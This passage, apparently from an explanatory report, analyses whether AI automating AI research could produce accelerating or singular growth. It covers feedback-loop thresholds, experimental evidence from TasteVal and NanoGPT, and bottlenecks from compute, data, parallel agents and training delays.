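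Compute efficiency is a more suitable measure for the feedback loop than the final score. The loop depends on how much a better model adds to research effort, and doubling the efficiency of experiments has much the same effect as doubling the chips available for them. Measuring research effort by the final score would count part of the growing difficulty of further improvements twice, because β already represents that difficulty in the equation.

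### What better experiments add to the loop

*TasteVal* also allows a comparison between spending more on one model and switching to a newer one. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, although the uncertainty range includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The estimated gain equals only about six weeks of the trend in improvement from model to model. The longer-thinking version performed about as well as Opus 5.5 but cost 42 per cent more, so at least in this test, switching to a newer model was the cheaper way to make progress.

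Jaffe and Sherburn connect their trend to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which counted only the gain from more effective AI researchers. In *TasteVal*, each additional ECI point made experimental compute go about 15 per cent further. If a developer splits its research spending equally between experiments and AI researchers, and each point makes the AI researchers 25 per cent more effective, the average gain in research effort is 20 per cent per point. That is above the threshold of roughly 15 per cent for self-sustaining acceleration. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, with the rest split equally, the average falls to about 13 per cent, below that threshold.

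This calculation extends a short trend from small tasks to whole companies, so it shows what would be enough for acceleration but not that any developer has reached that level. The tasks also had clear scores that were quick to obtain. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. The older and newer models lost similar proportions, so this result gives no reason to think the trend would be slower on messier problems.

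None of 540 solutions that the models had chosen to submit contained a component that was new to the literature. The strongest submissions mostly combined known methods. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, and 92 per cent of their submissions followed existing recipes or combined published methods. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to produce a new idea and make it competitive, so the test can't settle whether models will stop making progress without inventions.

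### Friction and duplicated work

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the self-improvement loop to weaken as developers rely on it more. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He doesn't use equations, but each source of friction he describes corresponds to a part of the feedback model.

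One objection is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging other abilities. In the model, this lowers the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, because a more capable agent still helps with only part of the job. *TasteVal* weakens this objection somewhat. Lambert regards intuition as the core of a researcher's value, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts at one form of intuition, though only on problems with a single score.

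Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, which lowers λ. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 agents make discoveries only 100 times as fast as one agent, and with λ at 0.3 only 16 times as fast. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large swarms of agents bring dramatic gains. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that caps the speed-up from working in parallel. If agents can share out 95 per cent of a job but must do the rest in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast. λ then falls towards zero as the number of agents grows.

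People also limit how much research agents can do. Many researchers can direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Managers also decide which projects get expensive computing time. Lambert doubts that they would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it, though he considers this friction fairly small. Both limits lower the elasticity of research effort, because improving a model doesn't give its supervisors more hours or its project more chips. Lambert also worries that AI systems become harder to improve as they grow more complex, which amounts to a higher β.

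Friction weakens the feedback loop only if it grows with scale. If agents waste half their work at every scale, progress is slower, but the feedback exponent and the threshold for acceleration stay the same. Lambert claims that waste and repetition do increase with the number of agents. To test this, researchers could give the same problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and measure how much of their work overlaps, then repeat the test with a newer model to see whether the overlap shrinks.

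### From small tests to large training runs

In the NanoGPT and *TasteVal* tests, a person chose the problem. Researchers at an AI company must first decide which problems are worth their time and chips, and a poor choice can waste months of well-designed experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn don't measure this skill, and they warn that their trend is too optimistic for research taste as a whole if models learn to choose problems more slowly than to design experiments.

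The tests were also tiny: a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so GPT-5.5 could try about 650 variants. METR notes that testing whether a change helps a leading model can cost millions of dollars in computing. Even at $1 million per trial, the same search would cost $650 million. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but some of those gains disappear in larger ones. The maintainer of the NanoGPT contest thought the agents' adjustments would be less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

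Gains from small tests can still carry over to large models. Muon began as a method for training NanoGPT, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. People invented Muon, but Cunningham and Shetty also describe AI improving a large system directly. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, made an important piece of the code for training Gemini 23 per cent faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

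## Allowing for parts of the loop that AI does not improve

Google's AlphaEvolve made one part of the code for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, but this cut total training time by just 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* These figures imply that the code had taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

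AI will improve some parts of the loop faster than others, and the parts that improve slowly will make up more and more of the remaining cost. The feedback equation leaves out this effect because it assumes a constant exponent, which is probably its weakest assumption. With a constant exponent, a one per cent gain in efficiency always raises the flow of discoveries by the same percentage, however many gains came before it.

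### Growth spurts and ceilings

Cunningham and colleagues describe the problem with two components whose costs add. If training a model requires two processes with efficiencies A1 and A2, the overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both efficiencies start at 1, so each process uses one unit of compute and the total is two. A tenfold improvement in A2 cuts the total to 1.1, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. A further tenfold improvement raises this to 1.98 times. No improvement in A2 can more than double overall efficiency while A1 stays the same.

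The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to A2 equals the second process's share of the total cost. It falls from 0.5 to 0.09 after the first tenfold improvement in A2. Since this elasticity is one of the factors in the loop gain, the loop weakens as AI improves the second process.

A loop can therefore start above the threshold and still fade. Suppose AI can improve a process that uses 90 of every 100 units of compute, while the other 10 units stay fixed. Suppose also that a one per cent gain in overall efficiency raises the flow of improvements by one per cent, and that β is 0.6. The loop gain then starts at 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The table shows how this invented case changes as the first process needs less compute, with both growth rates set to 100 at the start.

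| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Growth rate of that process's efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 | 123 | 109 |
| 15 | 25 | 137 | 91 |
| 5 | 15 | 118 | 44 |
| 1 | 11 | 61 | 6 |

Overall progress speeds up until the total cost has halved, and then it slows. The process that AI improves keeps accelerating for longer, until its share of the cost falls to 60 per cent and the loop gain reaches 1, but its improvements contribute less and less to overall progress. In the last row, it is still improving at more than half its original pace, while overall progress has almost stopped. Training ends up nine times as efficient, and could never become more than ten times as efficient without improvements to the other process.

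Someone who measured the loop near the start would correctly find self-sustaining acceleration, but it would not last unless AI also began to speed up work on the slow component. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They would like developers to record which kinds of algorithm AI is improving most.

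Some components also have hard limits. Engineers cannot use more than a chip's full capacity, and if they store a model's numbers less precisely to save computation, they still need at least one bit for each. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, guesses that careful engineering might make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient on the same hardware. Many months later, after the easy fixes, perhaps a threefold improvement remains possible.

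These ceilings are easy to miss because new hardware keeps creating inefficiencies for engineers to fix. In the post's example, a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers their utilisation from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 per cent. That looks like a 1.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but it is double counting if the new chips were already counted at their normal utilisation. With a fixed stock of chips, engineers would not keep getting new inefficiencies of this kind to fix, so past rates of improvement may be a poor guide to how long AI could sustain them.

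### Components that improve one another

Although bottlenecks weaken a loop, links between its components can strengthen it. Better training methods produce a more capable model, which may find cheaper ways to run AI systems. The same budget can then run more AI researchers to look for better training methods.

Suppose there are two components and that one per cent more of either raises the flow of improvements to both by 0.6 per cent:

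dA1/dt = k A1^0.6 A2^0.6

dA2/dt = k A1^0.6 A2^0.6

If either A1 or A2 stays fixed, the other has a feedback exponent of 0.6 and its growth rate falls. But if both start at the same level and grow together, each follows dA/dt = k A^1.2, and the growth rate rises. With the starting values used earlier for p = 1.2, both would reach a singularity in year 5.

Economists handle uneven cases by putting the elasticities in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage change in the flow of improvements to the row's component when the column's component increases by one per cent.

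| | 1% more of A1 | 1% more of A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of improvements to A1 | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Flow of improvements to A2 | +0.6% | +0.6% |

If both components rise by 1 per cent, both flows rise by 1.2 per cent. When every flow rises by the same multiple of the percentage increase in its own component, that multiple is an eigenvalue of the matrix, so 1.2 is an eigenvalue here. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. With only one component, the matrix is just the feedback exponent p, and the rule reduces to the familiar condition that p exceeds 1.

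For two components that would each fade alone, Cunningham and colleagues give an equivalent test that needs no eigenvalues. It subtracts each component's own elasticity from 1 and multiplies the two results. Growth accelerates if the product of the cross elasticities (the effects of each component on the other) is larger than that number. In the example, the first product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the product of the cross elasticities is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so growth accelerates.

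Because the cross elasticities multiply, each component has to help improve the other. If both elasticities are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and growth accelerates. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the sum is the same, but the product is only 0.09 and growth fades. If either is zero, there is no loop between the components, however large the other is.

The rule describes a loop's strength at one moment, so bottlenecks can still weaken it later. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the link from cheaper AI labour to better training methods is weak now, because agents in the NanoGPT tests gained less and less from more spending. But METR's newer agents kept improving for longer than its older ones, so the link may be getting stronger. If the link disappeared, AI systems could become cheaper to run at an accelerating rate without getting any better at improving their own training.

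### Revenue, chips and data

The same method can include industries outside AI research. Davidson and colleagues combine technological loops, in which progress in one research sector helps others, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will.

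Hardware can also be part of the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the older example of computer chips that run better tools for designing chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, the loop that involves factories. A hardware loop could take much longer to have an effect, so any acceleration it sustained might be less sudden.

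A company can have an economic loop long before AI changes the whole economy. Better models bring in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips for training and experiments that help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the core software loop and these economic loops, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1.

We can use their formula to see how much revenue might matter. Let y be the proportional increase in a developer's budget for each additional ECI point. Suppose the software loop has their upper estimate of 0.56, capability has an elasticity of 6.5 to both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, returns to research are 1, and compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. Leaving out data, the condition becomes

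0.56 + 6.5y + (2/3 × 6.5y) > 1

The second term is the effect of buying more training compute, and the third is the effect of buying more research compute. The condition holds if y is above about 4 per cent per point, or about 6.6 per cent if the software loop is half as strong.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8 per cent per point. Taken at face value, this rate would put the combined loop above the threshold even though the software loop is below it.

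That comparison probably overstates y. Revenue also grows because new customers find uses for existing models, and developers have funded much of their spending with investors' money instead of sales. The formula also holds only if more money buys proportionally more chips, which is more realistic for one company than for a whole industry bidding for the same supply. Since compute would be growing, the result would not count as self-sustaining acceleration on fixed resources. Still, the calculation shows that even modest revenue growth could matter as much as AI's direct help with research.

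There is much less evidence of a loop through the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If AI adds little to the economy, developers cannot keep increasing their spending much faster than the economy grows. Local opposition can also block the loop. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

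Data could create a feedback loop, because wider use of AI produces more data, which can improve the next model. But data could also become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, a large number of AI researchers might run short of data while they still had plenty of ideas about algorithms.

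A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests how large this effect could be. Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs about 600 times less to train than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. The author guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, better learning algorithms 5, and improved engineering 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but the author chose them to check whether the overall account was plausible and did not measure them separately.

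Whether data limits RSI depends on the kind of data. Filtering poor text out of a training set gives mostly a one-time gain. Developers can more easily keep producing exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI can help design them. They can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, or train a model to quickly give the answers that another model reached after long reasoning. For skills that require real-world practice, though, AI researchers may have to wait for people to use the models.

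Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposite argument from Ho and colleagues, that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. In that case, AI could relieve the data shortage by improving the algorithms. The two arguments lead to very different forecasts, but it is hard to choose between them using past models because developers usually changed data and algorithms together.

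### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli's growth model counts the compute that runs the researchers but not the compute for their experiments, though the paper acknowledges that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back progress. How much a shortage would slow progress depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments.

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If K is experimental compute, L is research labour and both start at 1, research effort is

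F = (s K^ρ + (1 − s) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here s is compute's initial share, the percentage by which research effort initially rises if compute rises by one per cent. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well the inputs replace each other. They are good substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when it is negative, in which case a shortage of one makes adding more of the other much less useful. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^s L^(1−s).

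The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed, both initial shares are one half, and a developer adds research labour.

| | Labour up 100 times | Labour up 10,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 30 times | 2,550 times | none |
| Middle case (ρ = 0) | 10 times | 100 times | none |
| Mild complements (ρ = −0.2) | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
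| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The last row is a slightly different form of the earlier problem, in which two sources of difficulty add together. Once labour is plentiful, almost all of the remaining difficulty comes from the shortage of compute.

Tom Davidson uses a ρ of −0.2 as an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most 32 times as fast if compute's initial share is one half, or 7.6 times as fast if it is two-thirds. Either would still be a very large temporary speed-up, so RSI could still matter even if a compute bottleneck rules out endless acceleration.

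Whitfill and Wu work out when the feedback loop accelerates growth if AI replaces human researchers and compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are good substitutes, returns to research must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. In the middle case, returns to research multiplied by labour's share must exceed 1. If labour and compute are complements, more AI labour eventually stops helping, and growth accelerates only if discoveries get easier as A rises (a negative β). In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

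To find out which case is realistic, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, this suggests that compute can readily replace labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily it can do so. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

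The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model produce conflicting estimates. In the version that treats all research compute alike, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are good substitutes. The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without more large experiments.

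The evidence for both estimates is weak. It consists of only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the employee counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

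A constant error would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption is especially awkward for the version based on large experiments, because it implies that every company could always run the same number of them. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Its close statistical fit is weak evidence that it is right, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

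The first estimate has problems too. If total compute were the right input, adding training compute to the analysis should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. Calculating compute prices another way lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements. In theory, a σ below that threshold puts a limit on research effort, but with equal initial shares the limit is more than 300 times the starting level, so the developer might not notice it for a long time.

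Past growth provides some evidence against a severe bottleneck. The amount of compute per researcher has changed enormously, and research has not stalled for lack of either input. This is a good argument against strong complementarity between labour and total compute, but a weaker one against a bottleneck in large experiments, because the compute they need has grown along with the total. AI might also reduce the need for large training runs by learning to predict their results from much smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability fixed, though a more capable AI researcher might be better at it.

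Even the middle case would weaken the loop considerably. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies. If the elasticity of research effort to compute is also two-thirds, labour's elasticity is one-third. With compute fixed, this divides the loop gain by three and puts all their central estimates below 1. For OpenAI, their figures give returns to research of about 0.96, which this adjustment reduces to 0.32.

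Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of existing data. They propose giving researchers random amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also propose separating the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, since a large contribution from data would make a software-only explosion less likely.

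A full test would be expensive, and only a few companies have enough compute to check whether an idea works at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could also ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but if managers expected little extra progress from doubling the staff alone, that would be useful evidence of a bottleneck.

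### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A shortage of compute may limit the use of new algorithms as well as their discovery. The evidence comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

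Most of the improvements helped surprisingly little, and many made training less than twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. If AI agents find many small improvements, testing each one separately may likewise exaggerate their combined value.

The larger gains depended on the size of the training run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In small tests, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target but 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that even an early kind of Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

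They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to a correction in 2022, when developers learned to use more training data relative to the size of the model. Other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the combined factor to about 3,360. The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 per cent of this gain when it is measured in logarithms, which give equal weight to equal percentage gains.

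The analysis gives better evidence that scale matters than of how much it matters, because the exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far beyond that size turns a small error in a scaling exponent into a large error in the estimate. A better way to train large LSTMs might also have reduced the Transformer's advantage. The analysis leaves part of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate unexplained, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

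If this account is right, some measured algorithmic progress happens without any new discoveries. If a developer adopted the Transformer and then trained larger models each year without otherwise changing its method, the models' efficiency would appear to keep rising compared with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to a standard Transformer.

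This matters for estimates of the loop gain, because they usually assume that research produced all the measured progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that efficiency grew 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. Using these rates in the calibration that gave a loop gain of 0.56 lowers the gain to 0.47 and 0.21, respectively. The smaller figure may not be right for a company with a large fixed stock of chips, but it shows how much of the loop's apparent strength could come from growing compute.

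Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. The elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency has fallen from 1 to 0, so the loop gain is zero however good the AI researchers are. If the developer then doubles its compute, capability rises fourfold, because the larger training run can also use better algorithms that were already available.

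Fixed compute could also stop researchers from finding those algorithms. A method that is valuable in a large training run may look unimpressive in a small one, or even make results worse. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers who expected ever more compute had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs. Davidson, however, argues that with fixed hardware, researchers would lose the easy gains that came with each new scale, and AI would have to find enough improvements at a scale that people had already searched.

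The NanoGPT contest suggests that such a search can find large gains. Its contributors made training more than 20 times faster, a far larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The comparison isn't exact, because the contest measures time and so also rewards code that makes better use of the chips. Contributors also began with a program that had plenty of room for improvement, some of it from existing techniques. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that developers' focus on large training runs means small ones have little left to gain.

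## Allowing for the time each round of improvement takes

A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, but a leading AI model took about three months to train in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The feedback equation leaves out this delay by treating every efficiency gain as immediately available to the AI researchers, as if a developer could update its models continuously.

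This delay matters little while efficiency doubles every year or so, but it matters a great deal near a singularity. In the earlier case with p = 1.2, the first doubling after year 4 takes less than seven weeks, and the next is faster still. Efficiency would double twice during a single three-month training run, so models still in training would have to do the research behind the second doubling.

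Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. He argues that this time largely determines how explosive RSI can become.

### Growth between exponential and singular

Ord's argument starts with the smooth equation but replaces the power law with an unspecified function, giving dA/dt = f(A). When f is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other functions can avoid the singularity. If dA/dt = A log A (using the natural logarithm), A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

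To find out whether a function leads to a singularity, we can add up the time A spends at each level on its way up. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting value A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity at time t* if and only if this integral converges, meaning that the total is finite. The table shows how many months successive doublings take for three functions, though time is in years in the equations.

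| Doubling | f(A) = A | f(A) = A log A | f(A) = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 3 |
| 4 to 8 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 16 to 32 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| All doublings | no limit | no limit | 6 |

With A log A, each doubling takes less time than the last, but infinitely many doublings would still take infinite time. The first thousand doublings take just under seven years, and the first million take just under fourteen.

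Growth of this kind isn't necessarily milder than growth towards a singularity. If growth under A log A starts at 100 per cent a year, as it does in the case with p = 1.2, then A, measured in multiples of its starting value, stays ahead of that case until the last thousandth of a second before the singularity in year 5.

Moravec came across this middle ground while modelling computers that produce the knowledge needed to build faster computers. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he found that growth was exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, and singular if it rose with the square of knowledge, but he couldn't solve the cases in between. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that growth is enormously fast but has no singularity if computing power rises as x(1 + log x), where x is knowledge.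 Squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back.

Ord thinks A log A could describe real research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn from one another, total progress follows this form. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had defended the same form with a similar argument, and preferred it partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the range of suitable functions is narrow, and duplicated work or discoveries that get harder to make could easily put the loop outside that range.

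Measurements over a limited range cannot establish or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation, because whether A becomes infinite at a finite date depends on f at arbitrarily high levels of A. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, someone who assumes a power law will infer that a singularity is coming. But if growth keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

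### Why no finite number of rounds reaches infinity

Real improvements arrive in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough to treat as continuous. The steps in AI development can last months. If each round adds f(A) to the current level, then

A after the round = A + f(A)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 2, the first four rounds raise it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. In the smooth equation with the same function, A becomes infinite at time 0.5. If a round takes a year, that is halfway through the first round, when A is still 2 in the round-by-round model.

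If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite even with a more explosive function. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must become shorter and shorter.

Ord turns this into a theorem. If round n takes time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to A, there is a singularity exactly when

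ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity

Two conditions must both hold: the rounds must take a finite time in total, and their gains must add up without limit.

Ord illustrates this with a model he traces to Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

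Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two once AI had doubled the size of the computer-science community. It also assumed steady spending on new AI researchers. If a year's spending initially bought AI researchers equal in number to a tenth of the human community, his smooth equations reached infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they took less than five. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought hundredfold growth over the 11 years was very likely if new technologies kept computing costs falling.

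Moravec worked out how much faster each generation of computers has to be for an endless series of improvement rounds to take a finite amount of time. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first round's time, and the total grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, all the rounds together take about 1.6 times as long as the first.

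The theorem is about whether A becomes infinite in finite time, so it is a poor guide to how fast A grows. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes time proportional to 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. If the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, A exceeds 10^600 in just over two years, but there is never a singularity. In another example, the rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about a century, but its first four rounds add only about 2 to A. Most people would be far more worried about the first loop, even though it has no singularity.

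### What a fixed delay changes

The theorem treats the length of a round and the gain it brings as separate quantities. When research supplies the gains, they are linked, because a shorter round leaves less time for research. Suppose each new generation of AI researchers starts work at the beginning of a round and keeps up the same pace until the next generation replaces it. With rounds of length T, the feedback equation becomes

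A after the round = A + kT A^p

A loop with p below 1 still fades. With p = 0.5, k = 1 and one-year rounds, efficiency reaches 31 after ten years, compared with 36 in the smooth equation. Growth in the tenth year is about 20 per cent in both cases. Shortening the rounds only brings the result closer to the smooth curve, so faster training can't by itself turn a fading loop into an explosive one.

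A loop with p above 1 still accelerates, but much later. The next table compares three versions of the loop with p = 1.2, again starting at A = 1 with k = 1.

| Year | Smooth equation | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 98 | 33 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 201 | 26 |
| 5 | infinite | 2,400 | 76 |
| 6 | none | 100,000 | 256 |

If each round of improvement takes three months, the singularity disappears, but efficiency still rises about 40-fold in the sixth year, compared with three- to fourfold if each round takes a year. A developer with slow rounds could therefore have a self-sustaining loop for years before the acceleration became dramatic.

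The table also shows why Ord separates generation time from doubling time. The last round before year 6 triples efficiency, so the doubling time has fallen below two months even though each round still takes three months. A falling doubling time shows that growth is accelerating, but it doesn't necessarily mean that developers are completing rounds faster.

### A threshold that the delay does not move

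Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the same delay by tracing the effects of a small extra improvement. For example, a developer might find a trick that makes its AI slightly better than it would otherwise have been. The better AI speeds up later research, but the developer has also used up one of the easier discoveries, so the extra progress can either grow from one development cycle to the next or die away.

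Burtsev measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. The small lead over the original path is ξ (xi), and it changes according to

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vg ξ(t − τ)

Here v is the current pace of progress. The hardening of the research frontier, σ (sigma, unrelated to the elasticity of substitution), is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The realised gain, g, is how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, counting only the part that remains after testing, integration and training. The delay, τ (tau), is how long that gain takes to speed up research.

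The lead grows if g/σ is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is below 1. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, the hardening σ is β and the gain g is λ times the elasticity of research effort with respect to efficiency, so g/σ is the loop gain. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related threshold.

Neither τ nor v affects whether the ratio exceeds 1, so longer training runs can't make a self-amplifying loop fade, and more chips or staff can't make a fading loop self-amplifying, though they can raise the pace of progress. But the delay τ limits the lead's growth rate to at most ln(g/σ)/τ. With a ratio of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double, however many chips the developer buys. Cutting the delay to two months would allow it to double in about three and a half months.

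Just above the threshold, the lead grows very slowly, so the change may look like ordinary progress at first. Since progress can also be rapid below the threshold, Burtsev recommends measuring gain and hardening over successive development cycles instead of looking for a bend in benchmark scores.

To show how a period of amplification might end, Burtsev adds a ceiling on what the current research paradigm can achieve. Hardening rises without limit near the ceiling, which eventually pushes the ratio below 1. In the simulations, AGI (AI with broadly human-level ability) is halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way. All the simulations use a six-month delay and differ only in feedback strength. The peak ratios below come from applying Burtsev's formula to each case.

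| Peak ratio of gain to hardening | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

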